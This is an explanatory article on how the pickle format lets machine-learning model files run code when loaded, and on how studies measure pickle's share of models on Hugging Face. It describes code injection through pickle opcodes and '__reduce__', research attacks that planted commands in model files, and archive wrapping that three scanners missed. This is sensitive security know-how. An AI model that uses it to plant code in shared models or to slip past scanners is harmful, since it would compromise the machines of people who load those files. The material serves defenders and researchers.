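# How Much of the Public Model Supply Still Uses Pickle: Measurements of Unsafe File Formats on Model Hubs

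## Why can loading a model file run code?

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file and loading them again. Machine-learning developers adopted it early to save trained models, and many models shared online still come as pickle files. A pickle file consists of instructions, some of which can make the computer that loads the file run code. Newer formats hold only data. Published figures for the share of the public model supply that still involves pickle range from under 10% to about 80%, depending on what each scan counted.

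Most of that supply sits on model hubs, websites that host trained models for download. The largest, Hugging Face, has over 1.8 million models, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing a tool for loading pickle files more safely. Each model has a repository, meaning its own page and folder of files. One repository may hold the same model in several formats.

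### What a model file holds

A model file mainly contains weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stored in named arrays called tensors. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), a manual page of the most widely used machine-learning library, gives a toy model with two layers. The first layer turns four inputs into two outputs, and the second turns those two into one. The model has ten weights, in a 2-by-4 array and a 1-by-2 array, and three constants that the layers add to their results, for a total of 13 numbers. A large language model has billions of numbers in the same kind of named arrays.

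Weights are useless without the architecture, which specifies the model's layers and what each does with its input. Often a library's code defines the architecture, and the repository adds only a small text file of settings. Some formats store the architecture in the model file itself. To pause training and resume it later, a developer also needs the training state, such as the number of steps completed and the running averages the training procedure keeps for each weight.

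A running program holds a model in memory as objects that refer to one another. Serialization turns those objects into a sequence of bytes that a disk can store, and deserialization rebuilds them. A serialization format is a set of rules for doing both. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts model formats into two groups. Data-based formats allow only content that fits a fixed scheme. Code-based formats, the most familiar being pickle, contain instructions for reconstructing the objects.

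### How pickle rebuilds an object

Python's pickle module includes a small interpreter, which Kellas and colleagues call the Pickle Machine. It reads the file from start to end as a list of instructions, or opcodes. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile that each instruction can add items to or take items from. The item on top at the end is the loaded object.

The first example in Hugging Face's help page *Pickle Scanning* is a file that stores a single string of text. The file has five instructions, none of which can do any harm. The first gives the version of the format, and the second gives the length of the block that follows. The third puts the string on the stack, the fourth records it under the number 0 in case a later part of the object refers to it again, and the fifth stops the machine.

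Restoring an object of a type that a programmer has defined requires more information. In an example on the same help page, a program saves an object of a class named `Data`, with one attribute whose value is 42. The file then contains the name of the class, the name of the module where Python can find it, and the attribute with its value, but none of the class's code. According to Python's *pickle* manual page, the code is left out deliberately so that a developer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the older version. The loading program therefore has to get the class by importing the module named in the file.

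The opcodes `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a class or function by name and put it on the stack. Another opcode, `REDUCE`, takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. Ordinary objects depend on these calls when they are loaded. A class can have a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments that will recreate the object. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file when it saves the object, and calls the function when it loads the object. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that opens a second file and reads the weights from it.

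The function named in a pickle file need not be related to the object being loaded. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, and by default the unpickler imports it if the loading computer has it. Python's manual demonstrates this with a hand-made file that names the function for passing commands to the operating system and gives it a command that prints "hello world". Loading the file runs that command. The file uses the same instructions that would rebuild a legitimate tensor, and a different command would run the same way.

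A pickle file stores functions by name, so an attacker cannot put a new function directly in it. But the file can name a built-in Python function that executes text as code, and it can also hold the text to execute. In a second demonstration, Hugging Face adds code this way to a pickle file containing a message for a friend. When the file is loaded, the added code prints its own text, and the original message still loads intact. A tampered model can likewise load and work normally, giving its user no sign that other code has run.

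Qin and colleagues identify a danger less obvious than importing and calling. Some opcodes alter an existing object, for instance by adding an entry to a table. The table usually belongs to the model, but it can also belong to the running Python program, in which case the file changes how that program behaves afterwards.

The code runs during loading, before the model receives any input, so a user who loads a model only to inspect it is as exposed as one who uses it. Hugging Face's scanner lists the instructions in a pickle file without executing them. Python's manual warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." Kellas and colleagues trace public discussion of the danger back to 2011.

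### Files with pickle inside

Few models come as a bare pickle file (`.pkl`). Most pickle on the hubs comes from PyTorch's save function, `torch.save`, which uses pickle by default. Its files usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`, and on Hugging Face often in `.bin`, as in `pytorch_model.bin`.

PyTorch model files have been ZIP archives since version 1.6.0. According to PyTorch's manual, a folder named `data` normally holds the raw numbers, and two small entries record the version and the byte order. `data.pkl` is a pickle of everything else: the names, the shapes, and the instructions for fitting the numbers together. Nearly all the bytes in a large model are therefore raw numbers, which can't run code. But the loader has to process `data.pkl` to interpret them, and a few instructions added there are enough to make it run code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default refused functions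 outside an approved list, which reduces the danger, but the files still contain pickles.

joblib, a Python library often used with scikit-learn (a toolkit for classical machine-learning methods such as decision trees), handles large arrays more efficiently than plain pickle but builds on the same protocol. Its developers did not mean it for public sharing. According to joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, the loading function is for "controlled, internal pipelines", and its safety guarantees cover only files that the user produced. dill extends pickle to more kinds of Python object and can save an entire interpreter session, so that a user can continue the work on another computer. Its project page adds that dill is not intended to be secure against maliciously constructed data. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* lists a close relative, cloudpickle, which can store custom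 code that is not part of any installed package, and notes for pickle, joblib and cloudpickle alike that loading can execute arbitrary code.

The pickle family consists of pickle, `torch.save` files, joblib and dill. Loading any of them involves interpreting a pickle stream, whatever the file is called and however many layers of packaging surround it. Qin and colleagues likewise define a pickle-based model as a file that can't be loaded without interpreting at least one such stream. They point out that machine-learning libraries also wrap pickle in TAR and GZ archives, so a scan that looks only for `.pkl` files will miss most pickle-based models.

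### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to replace pickle for weights. The layout is simple enough to describe in full, and Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* does so in a few lines:

1. Eight bytes hold a number, the length of the header.
2. The header follows, as text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. For each tensor it gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where the tensor's bytes begin and end.
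3. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves.

One sample entry in that description is for a tensor of shape 1 by 16 by 256, stored as two-byte numbers. The tensor has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes, so if it comes first in the file, its start and end positions are 0 and 8,192. A loader reads the length and the header, then splits the remaining bytes into arrays. It never looks up a function, so even a tensor named after a dangerous Python function would load as an array.

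The header may also contain free-form notes, but only as text. Every byte after the header must belong to a tensor, so no one can hide a second file in unused space. The header is limited to 100 megabytes, which, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, keeps a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

Even when a file format contains no instructions, the software that reads it can have flaws. When the security firm Trail of Bits (2023) examined the safetensors library, it found, among other problems, that the code did not check the stated positions of tensors against the actual amount of data. It also found that the utility for converting PyTorch files could be made to run arbitrary code, since converting a pickle usually means loading it first. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* still judged the format safe, and announced that Hugging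 Face's transformers library would from then on install safetensors automatically.

GGUF, released in August 2023, is a file format for running language models on one's own computer with the ggml library and programs built on it. A GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata comes next, as a list of keys and values in which each value has one of thirteen declared types, such as a whole number, a string or a list. The file then lists the tensors with their shapes and positions, and ends with the tensors' numbers.

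GGUF holds more than safetensors does because its designers wanted one file to contain everything a program needs to load the model. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, has fields for the number of layers, the vocabulary, and the name of the architecture, such as `llama`. The program that runs the model must have its own code for that architecture, though a future version of the format may include a full description of the computation. The closest thing to code in a GGUF file is the chat template, which is written in the template language Jinja and describes how to lay out a conversation for the model. Loading the file only reads the template as text. A program that uses the template later has to interpret it, and the safety of that step depends on the program.

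Several other formats fall between pickle and safetensors in safety, and specialists judge them differently. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, stores the computation along with the weights. Hugging Face rates it as safe, while Kellas and colleagues note that it permits operations that could be abused in specific settings, though nobody has observed a real attack. NumPy files normally hold plain arrays, but an array of Python objects needs pickle to load, so Qin and colleagues had to test such files individually. Hugging Face also rates HDF5, the older format of the Keras library, as safe, but Kellas and colleagues list it among the formats that permit executable metadata or callbacks.

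### What pickle can store that safetensors cannot

Many models can be converted from pickle to safetensors without losing anything. A standard `.bin` file and its safetensors counterpart contain exactly the same weights, as Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* explains, and a library supplies the architecture in either case.

Some models are more than a set of named arrays, and pickle can save them because it can store almost any Python object. The developers of skops, a safer way to save scikit-learn models, describe this flexibility as both pickle's main advantage and the source of its insecurity. With `torch.save`, a developer can save a whole model as one object, including its settings and the way its parts connect, and then load it with a single call if the code for its classes is installed. PyTorch recommends saving only the weights, for compatibility, but not every library does this.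 According to Qin and colleagues, many models in the YOLO family, which detect objects in images, rely on custom functions to rebuild components such as the part that outputs the detections.

Training state includes running averages, which are arrays that safetensors could hold. It also includes counters, schedules and settings, which are often Python objects of various types. Saving everything in one pickle takes less work than splitting it up, so some repositories keep their weights in safetensors but also include a side file. A side file is a pickle-family file that holds something other than the weights, such as the training settings.

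Kellas and colleagues attribute part of pickle's persistence to developers' familiarity with PyTorch and to difficulties converting models between formats.

### An unsafe format and a malicious file

A file in a format that can carry code usually contains only the instructions needed to rebuild a model. Qin and colleagues looked at popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 8,859 files with a valid result from the hub's own pickle scan. The scan labelled 21 of them "unsafe", about 0.2%. That label means only that a file is suspicious. When the team used files labelled "unsafe" to compare scanners, it treated them as harmless and counted every alert as a false alarm. A count of pickle files also includes models that the hub's scan labels "safe", such as the most downloaded pickle-based model in the collection, which comes from OpenAI and has 7.2 million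 downloads a month.

Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that collect details of the user's system, steal credentials, or open a connection through which an attacker can control the computer. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on the hub use pickle. A malicious file can do harm only when someone loads it with software that allows its instructions to run. Download figures do not show whether that happened, since a person may download a repository and open only the safetensors copy of the weights.

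Most scans of model hubs count how many repositories contain a file in a format that could carry code. This measures how much users have to take on trust. Other evidence is needed to estimate how many files are malicious or how many people they have harmed.

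## How does a scan decide that a file is pickle, and that it is unsafe?

Researchers scanning a model hub have to sort thousands or even millions of files by format. They identify a file's format from its name, its first bytes, the hub's own security scan, or a trial load in isolation, and each method produces different errors. They also have to choose what to count and which formats to call unsafe, and these choices can change the resulting percentage more than misidentified files do.

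### File names

The easiest method is to classify files by extension, the ending of the file name. Hugging Face's programming interface lists the files in each repository, so a researcher can classify a whole hub without downloading any models. Kellas and colleagues used this method, counting files ending in `.pkl`, `.pickle`, `.joblib`, `.dill`, `.pt`, `.pth` and `.bin` as pickle. They put files with a dozen other endings, including `.ckpt`, `.npy`, `.onnx` and `.h5`, in a residual class. They acknowledge that an extension suggests what a file contains but doesn't prove it.

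Some extensions are ambiguous. `.bin` is short for "binary" and can be used for almost any file that is not text. `pytorch_model.bin` is a pickle-family file, but another program can save raw numbers with the same extension. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the manual of a tool for checking model files, lists `.bin` as a pickle file type only "when containing pickle data".

A `.ckpt` file is a "checkpoint", a copy of a model saved during training. It may come from PyTorch, whose checkpoints normally contain pickle, or from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, which has its own checkpoint format. Kellas and colleagues put `.ckpt` files in the residual class, and *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted them as TensorFlow, so both studies' pickle counts leave out PyTorch checkpoints with this ending. Qin and colleagues treated the files as possible pickle and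 checked them.

The NumPy extension `.npy` is also ambiguous, because only arrays of Python objects need pickle. `.nemo` files, from an NVIDIA toolkit, are TAR archives that can contain a pickle checkpoint, but Kellas and colleagues put them in the residual class too.

Qin and colleagues measured how often file extensions wrongly identify a file as pickle. They collected 10,125 files with any of 13 extensions that can indicate pickle and found that 580 (5.7%) did not need pickle to load. Their list was broad and included `.zip` and `.npy`, so a narrower list would probably include fewer such files but miss more real pickles.

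### First bytes

Many formats begin with a fixed signature, which a program can check whatever the file's name. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, used extensions only to find candidate files and then applied these rules in order (two-character codes such as 80 stand for single bytes):

1. A file that begins with the byte 93 and the letters "NUMPY" is a NumPy file.
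2. A file that begins with the byte 89 and the letters "HDF" is an HDF5 file.
3. If the first eight bytes give a length, and well-formed JSON of that length follows, the file is safetensors.
4. A file that begins with "PK" and the bytes 03 and 04 is a ZIP archive. An archive with an entry named `constants.pkl`, or with a certain code folder, is TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's computation as well as its weights. An archive with a NumPy file inside counts as NumPy, and any other archive counts as a `torch.save` file.
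5. A file that begins with the byte 80 is pickle. Telltale strings further on identify joblib and dill.

These rules resolve most of the doubt about `.bin` and `.ckpt`, but not about `.npy`. The check reads only the NumPy signature, which is the same whether the array holds numbers or pickled objects. The paper gives no rule for ONNX, a format without a fixed signature, although it reports 1,919 ONNX files.

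The pickle rule also misses some pickle files. Only newer versions of the format begin with the byte 80, and Python still loads the older ones. The file that Hugging Face uses to demonstrate the danger, the message for a friend with added code, is in an older version. It begins with the letter "c", the code for the `GLOBAL` instruction, so a program that looked for the byte 80 would not recognise it as pickle.

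Packaging can also hide the signature. Qin and colleagues wrapped a harmless test command in a TAR archive that PyTorch can load and in six compressed forms that joblib can load. All seven files ran the command when loaded, but three established scanners failed to scan any of them.

PyTorch files from before version 1.6.0 are not ZIP archives and can begin with the byte 80, which makes them look like plain pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, added a check for two strings that identify such files. The check changes which format in the pickle family these files are counted under, but not the family's total.

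### The hub's scan and a trial load

Researchers can also reuse the hub's own scans. Hugging Face runs three scanners on every uploaded file, according to *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026). One of them, the open-source picklescan, reports the functions and classes that a pickle file imports, and the hub displays this list beside the file. Picklescan can look inside PyTorch's ZIP archives, so it finds the `data.pkl` within a `pytorch_model.bin` (PyPI, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*).

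A valid result from this scan is good evidence that a file contains pickle, even when the label is "safe". Qin and colleagues accepted it as sufficient for 8,859 of their 10,125 files. They found that 685 of the 1,266 files without a valid result were also pickle, so relying on the hub alone would have missed about 7% of the pickle files they identified.

Qin and colleagues tested what happens when these leftover files are loaded. They opened PyTorch-type files with `torch.load` inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that limits the damage from any hidden code. They loaded NumPy files in a restricted mode that refuses pickled objects, and they looked for the pickle checkpoint inside NeMo archives. They could not access one file, so it remained undetermined.

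A trial load is the most direct test of whether a file belongs to the pickle family, which is defined by whether loading involves a pickle stream. But it can fail for reasons unrelated to format. When Casey and colleagues loaded more than 10,000 files to test attacks on them, 432 attempts failed, mainly because a library was missing or had the wrong version. Loading also requires the whole file, which may be many gigabytes, so the method suits a small sample or the files in a larger sample that are still in doubt after other checks.

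### Files, repositories and downloads

Even if every file's format is known, a scan can report several different shares. Take an invented hub with four repositories:

- Repository A has `model.safetensors` and `training_args.bin`.
- Repository B has `pytorch_model.bin` and `model.safetensors`.
- Repository C has `best.pt`.
- Repository D has `model.gguf`.

Three of the six files here are `.bin` or `.pt` files, and all three are pickle, so pickle accounts for 50% of files. An any-pickle repository has at least one pickle-family file. A, B and C qualify, which is 75% of repositories. Only B and C, or 50% of repositories, have model weights in pickle. A pickle-only repository offers its weights only in pickle-family formats. Only C qualifies, which is 25% of repositories.

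The right figure depends on the question. A user who refuses to load pickle can still use the models in A, B and D, so the pickle-only share measures how much of the supply that user would lose. A hub operator needs to know where code might be hidden, so A matters as much as C.

File counts also depend on how developers divide their models, since large models often come in several parts. If the safetensors copy in B came in eight parts, the hub would have 13 files and pickle would fall from 50% to 23% of them, with no change in what anyone could load. The shares of repositories would stay the same.

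Weighting by downloads changes the percentages again. Suppose people download A 700 times a month, B 200 times, and C and D 50 times each. Any-pickle repositories then receive 95% of downloads, and pickle-only repositories receive 5%.

### Side files

Repositories like A are common because the transformers library's training tool, the Trainer, saves the settings of a training run in a file named `training_args.bin`. Ohayon and colleagues note that the library writes these files automatically and that they are very common. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to load training_args*, PyTorch's save function produces the file, and the Trainer's upload command sends it to the hub along with everything else. A developer can therefore publish a pickle file without choosing the format or even knowing that the file exists.

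The settings file in lysandre's *test-trainer* repository, *training_args.bin*, is 4.16 kilobytes. The weights of a model with one billion two-byte numbers take up two gigabytes, almost half a million times as much. Either the settings file or pickled weights of that size would be enough to include a repository in a count of those with any pickle file.

Hugging Face's Trainer can leave other side files. Its code uses the names `optimizer.pt`, `scheduler.pt` and `scaler.pt` for parts of the training state, and `trainer_state.json` for a plain-text record of the run.

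A scan that identifies formats more accurately would still count a side file such as `training_args.bin`, which is a pickle-family file. The count is therefore not the number of pickled models. The rule that Kellas and colleagues used puts both A and B in the class of repositories with pickle and safetensors. Their paper describes repositories in this class as containing both versions of a model, which is true of B but not of A. To separate the two, a scan would have to exclude known names such as `training_args.bin` or inspect each file's contents.

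Side files are still worth counting because an attacker can put code in a settings file as easily as in a weights file, and some people do load the settings. In the forum thread, a user asks how to open `training_args.bin`, and the answer is to call `torch.load`. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need to open that file. Counts of repositories that contain any pickle file are therefore useful for deciding which repositories to scan, but they overstate how many models still depend on pickle.

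### The count of March 2024

For their 2024 study, Casey and colleagues retrieved a list of 555,755 model repositories from Hugging Face on 18 March and selected the 4,023 with the most downloads. They downloaded these repositories, searched them for 16 file extensions, and applied the byte rules. They found 22,834 model files, of which 9,368 were safetensors. The other 13,466, or 59%, were in formats they call unsafe.

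The paper summarises this as 59% of models on Hugging Face, but the figure is a percentage of files, drawn from popular repositories that average almost six files each. The 16 extensions include `.bin`, so a `training_args.bin` would be counted as a model file. The 16 extensions do not include `.gguf`, and counting GGUF files would have increased the safe share.

The paper reports results for the attacks that the team attempted and for the files that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Together, these results account for all 13,466 "unsafe" files. The table combines them and adds the ratings from the study by Zhao and colleagues.

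| Format | Files | Rating by Casey and colleagues | Rating by Zhao and colleagues | Pickle family |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| safetensors | 9,368 | safe | not vulnerable | no |
| `torch.save` | 8,058 | unsafe | vulnerable | yes |
| NumPy | 2,357 | unsafe | not vulnerable | no |
| ONNX | 1,919 | unsafe | not vulnerable | no |
| HDF5 | 581 | unsafe | partly vulnerable | no |
| plain pickle | 539 | unsafe | vulnerable | yes |
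| joblib | 7 | unsafe | vulnerable | yes |
| TorchScript | 5 | unsafe | not rated | yes |

The pickle family has 8,058 + 539 + 7 + 5 = 8,609 files, about 38% of all the model files. It includes TorchScript because TorchScript archives contain pickle entries such as `constants.pkl`, though those five files barely affect the percentage. The other 4,857 "unsafe" files, more than a third of all the "unsafe" files, are NumPy, ONNX and HDF5.

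Casey and colleagues report that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 5,137 of the 13,466 files, or 38%, and explain that it covers only pickle-based formats. In the same breakdown, all 5,137 flagged files belong to the pickle family, so the scanner flagged about 60% of the files it was meant to cover. The restriction to pickle cannot explain why the other 3,472 pickle-family files had no flag. A 2024 count that relied on the hub's flags would have missed those files.

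### Which formats deserve the label "unsafe"

Zhao and colleagues rate 15 formats as vulnerable to code injection, partly vulnerable, or not known to be vulnerable. They place NumPy and ONNX in the last group, along with safetensors and GGUF. By their ratings, 13,644 of the 22,834 files from March 2024, or 60%, are in formats with no known vulnerability. Under another definition, 59% of the same files are unsafe.

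The disagreement over ONNX is about what the person loading the file has to do. Casey and colleagues supported their classification by attacking 10,528 files, and the attacks succeeded on 10,096 of them (96%). For pickle, joblib and `torch.save` files, they placed an instruction before the original model. Loading the file was enough to run the instruction, which created a text file containing the word "HACKED".

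For ONNX, the researchers stored Python code as text in the model's metadata, its descriptive notes. Loading the model did not run the code, so their own script had to read the text and execute it. They acknowledge that a victim would have to take this step, and suggest that an attacker could present it as necessary for the model to work.

This attack succeeded on 1,901 of the 1,919 ONNX files, but it mainly shows that ONNX files can hold text. Safetensors headers can also hold free-form text, so the same trick would work on the one format that Casey and colleagues call safe. If every format that can hold a hidden message counted as unsafe, almost no format would be safe. Zhao and colleagues argue more convincingly that ONNX limits a file to predefined operations and cannot create arbitrary objects, though their rating still depends on current knowledge.

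A NumPy file can contain pickled objects, but not all do. Casey and colleagues report no attack on NumPy files, and Zhao and colleagues call the format secure because it mainly stores arrays of numbers. The byte rules can't be used to determine how many of the 2,357 NumPy files held pickled objects. If all of them did, the pickle share in March 2024 would have been 48% instead of 38%. The true figure is probably close to 38%, since NumPy files normally hold plain numbers.

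The argument for calling HDF5 unsafe is stronger. Models made with the Keras library can include a Lambda layer, which wraps a function the developer chooses, and an attacker can use it to carry code. Casey and colleagues could not test this because they had trouble loading the models and altering their structure. They add that Keras versions above 2.13 require the program that loads the model to define the function, although an attacker could supply that program as well. Zhao and colleagues found the technique in use in 15 of the 91 malicious models they identified. A count of the pickle family leaves out this risk, but the omission is small in the March 2024 collection, where adding all the HDF5 files would raise the share from 38% to 40%.

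Hugging Face labels a file "safe" or "unsafe" based on which functions it imports, not on its format, so an ordinary `pytorch_model.bin` can be labeled "safe" on the hub and still count as unsafe in both studies. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

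## What share of all repositories on Hugging Face contain pickle?

In July 2024, about 60% of the Hugging Face repositories that held more than a description page contained at least one pickle-family file, an estimate based on counts by Zhao and colleagues. No one appears to have published a whole-hub count of pickle since then, and the hub has more than quadrupled in size. Newer whole-hub figures exist for safetensors and GGUF, but the two for safetensors, 6.6% of models and "over 700,000" models, contradict each other.

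### The count of July 2024

Zhao and colleagues scanned a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company, for malicious code. They obtained a list of 760,999 models on 12 July 2024 and excluded those with restricted access, leaving 705,991 repositories. Of these, 133,058 were empty except for a README file and a small Git configuration file. The remaining 572,933 had other files.

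The team then grouped the models by file extension and published these counts and percentages:

| Format group | Extensions | Count | Published percentage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PyTorch | `.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin` | 335,893 | 51.0% |
| Other pickle variants | `.pkl`, `.pickle`, `.joblib`, `.dill` | 26,696 | 4.1% |
| Keras | `.keras`, `.h5`, `.pb` | 17,739 | 2.7% |
| TensorFlow | `.pb`, `.tflite`, `.ckpt` | 16,395 | 2.49% |

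Zhao and colleagues add the PyTorch and pickle rows and conclude that over 55% of models use pickle-based serialization. That figure is a share of format entries, not of repositories. Zhao and colleagues note that one repository may contain several formats, so a repository with a `.bin` file and a safetensors file adds two entries to the total. If 335,893 is 51.0% of the total, the total is about 658,600, and the other rows imply much the same number. This is less than the 705,991 accessible repositories and more than the 572,933 non-empty ones.

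Each entry is probably a format found in a repository rather than an individual file. Non-empty repositories averaged 1.15 entries, which is much more plausible as a count of formats than of model files, since the popular repositories that Casey and colleagues downloaded in March 2024 averaged almost six model files each.

Between 58.6% and 63.3% of the 572,933 non-empty repositories contained pickle. PyTorch files were in 335,893 repositories, or 58.6%. Other pickle variants were in 26,696 repositories, some of which may also have had PyTorch files. If all of them did, the total share stays at 58.6%. If none did, 362,589 repositories had pickle, or 63.3%.

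The choice of denominator matters more than the overlap:

| Repositories included | Number | Lowest share with pickle | Highest share with pickle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accessible and non-empty | 572,933 | 58.6% | 63.3% |
| All accessible | 705,991 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| All listed, including restricted | 760,999 | 44.1% | 54.9% |

The last row has a wider range because nobody looked inside the 55,008 restricted repositories. The lower figure applies if none of them contained pickle, and the upper figure if all of them did.

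The first row is the most useful for measuring the public model supply because it excludes empty repositories. These contain no models, so including them lowers the shares of both pickle and safetensors. The second row gives the probability that a randomly chosen accessible repository on the hub contains pickle.

Sorting files by extension introduces errors into all three rows. PyTorch checkpoints ending in `.ckpt`, for example, count as TensorFlow. If every repository in the TensorFlow row held a PyTorch checkpoint and no other pickle file, the highest share for non-empty repositories would rise from 63.3% to 66.1%. Files that end in `.bin` but contain no pickle inflate the share instead. If the 5.7% error rate that Qin and colleagues measured for a broader list of extensions also applied to the PyTorch repositories, the 58.6% would fall to about 55%. With either correction, more than half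 of the non-empty repositories still had some pickle.

The count includes repositories whose only pickle file holds something other than model weights, and those that offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors, as is common among older models. Casey and colleagues examined repositories that had gained a safetensors copy through Hugging Face's conversion tool and found that 98.7% had kept their old PyTorch files.

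The totals give a rough idea of how many repositories had no alternative to pickle. Format entries outnumbered non-empty repositories by about 85,700, so if every non-empty repository had at least one of the counted formats, at most 85,700 had two or more. At least 250,000 of the repositories with PyTorch files, or 44% of all non-empty repositories, would then have had no format outside the pickle family. The assumption is doubtful because some repositories contain only settings or vocabulary files. Each of these lowers the minimum by one, so the pickle-only share in July 2024 may have been below 44%.

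### Empty and restricted repositories

Empty repositories made up 19% of the accessible hub in July 2024. Some are placeholders for models that may never be released. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes an account that created 14 repositories in one day in November 2026, 12 of them empty and named after models people expected to be released.

There is no comparable count of empty repositories for 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is a count by size from *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular. Wu, Yang and colleagues noticed that repositories without model files are often small, so they tried to exclude them by dropping every repository under 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes). This removed half of the 1,935,844 repositories created before September 2025. But 300 mebibytes is enough for about 157 million two-byte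 weights, so the rule also removed many small models. The true share of empty repositories must therefore be well below half.

Restricted repositories are a smaller problem by number, making up 7% of the list in July 2024. They include gated repositories, whose owners require users to ask for access before downloading. A scan that skips restricted repositories can still miss important models, since each repository counts once no matter how many users it has.

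### The figure of 6.6% for safetensors

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives a much lower figure for safetensors than expected. The paper studies how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another, for example when a developer trains an existing model further and publishes the result. An appendix reports that 6.6% of the models released with weights use safetensors. That would be at most 123,000 repositories, nearly three years after the format's release. A reader might conclude that more than 90% of models still used another format, most likely pickle.

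Laufer and colleagues collected each model's description page and metadata, such as its name, task, library, download count and tags. The figure does not come from a scan of files. For the sentence about safetensors, they cite only a Hugging Face page that lists models filtered by that format, which they visited on 21 July 2025. They do not say how many models the page listed or how many they regarded as released with weights.

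A month earlier, *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) had cited the same filtered page for a very different claim, that over 700,000 models used safetensors. That is about 38% of 1.86 million models. For 700,000 to be 6.6%, the hub would have needed 10.6 million models with weights, more than five times its total number of models.

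Counting only models with weights widens the disagreement, because a smaller denominator raises the share. If 19% of repositories were still empty in mid-2025, about 1.5 million were not, and 700,000 would be 46% of those.

The larger number is more credible. Such a total is easy to obtain, because filtering the hub's API by `safetensors` returns all models with that tag, according to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Sort models by parameter count*. The larger number also fits the July 2024 count. In that count, formats outside the table of Zhao and colleagues, including safetensors and GGUF, accounted for about 262,000 entries, so at most that many repositories had safetensors. Reaching 700,000 a year later would have taken at least 438,000 more. The hub gained about 1.1 million repositories in that year, so roughly 40% of the new ones would have needed safetensors, or fewer if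 owners of older repositories also added it.

The 6.6% may come from counting the wrong field. A model's metadata includes a single library name and a list of tags. A typical language model has `transformers` as its library and both `transformers` and `safetensors` among its tags, so a count of models whose library is `safetensors` would miss it. Some models do have `safetensors` as their library. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists it among the hub's dominant libraries, alongside transformers, peft and diffusers. Such models could plausibly make up 6.6% of the hub, but this is a guess because Laufer and colleagues do not describe their calculation. Until someone reproduces the figure, it should not be used as the share of repositories with safetensors files.

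Subtracting the safetensors share from 100% does not give the pickle share, even if the safetensors share is correct, because many repositories contain both formats and others contain only GGUF or no model at all. If 38% of repositories had safetensors in mid-2025, at most 62% were pickle-only, and the true share was lower because some repositories were empty or used other formats. The share with any pickle could have been above or below 62%.

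### Whole-hub lists since July 2024

Researchers have listed all the models on Hugging Face several times since the count by Zhao and colleagues, but for other purposes. Casey and colleagues used their list to find older repositories that were still active, so they could trace when developers adopted safetensors. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied popularity, and Erfan and colleagues studied documentation. *4M Models Scanned* is a progress report from Protect AI, a security company that checks files on the hub. Düzgün (2026) made the newest list while searching for malicious additions to GGUF files, for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

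| Date | Source | Repositories covered | Part examined more closely |
|---|---|---:|---|
| July 2024 | Zhao and colleagues | 760,999 | 705,991 accessible repositories |
| August 2024 | Casey and colleagues | 996,939 | 1,032 older repositories |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | 1.41 million | 4.47 million model versions |
| July 2025 | Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | metadata and description pages |
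| February 2026 | Wu, Yang and colleagues | 2,669,509 | 66,909 larger, older repositories with at least two likes |
| 2026 | Erfan and colleagues | 2,942,466 | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads |
| November 2026 | Düzgün | 3,273,389 | GGUF files and chat templates |

The size of the hub is not entirely certain. The August 2024 list has about 236,000 more repositories than the July list, an increase of 31%, though at most seven weeks separate them. In 2025, the hub gained an average of about 154,000 repositories every seven weeks, according to the creation dates that Erfan and colleagues collected. Growth probably explains only part of the gap, and the two teams may have obtained their lists in different ways.

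None of the later projects produced a pickle count for the whole hub. Wu, Yang and colleagues came closest. For each model in their crawl, they requested the names and sizes of the repository's files from Hugging Face, which is enough to count pickle files by extension. But they calculated their measures, including whether a model uses safetensors, only for the 66,909 repositories that passed their filters. These repositories make up 2.5% of the hub, and the filters removed everything small, new or without likes, so the share containing pickle among them would be a poor guide to the share in the rest.

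*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scan of 40,162 repositories that were last updated in 2025 and matched the keywords "pytorch" or "keras". These repositories held 88,789 files with PyTorch or Keras extensions. The scan analyzed 77,974 of them, leaving out models that needed external dependencies to run. The results confirm that many recently updated repositories contain such files, but they cannot show how common the files are on the hub because the repositories were chosen by framework.

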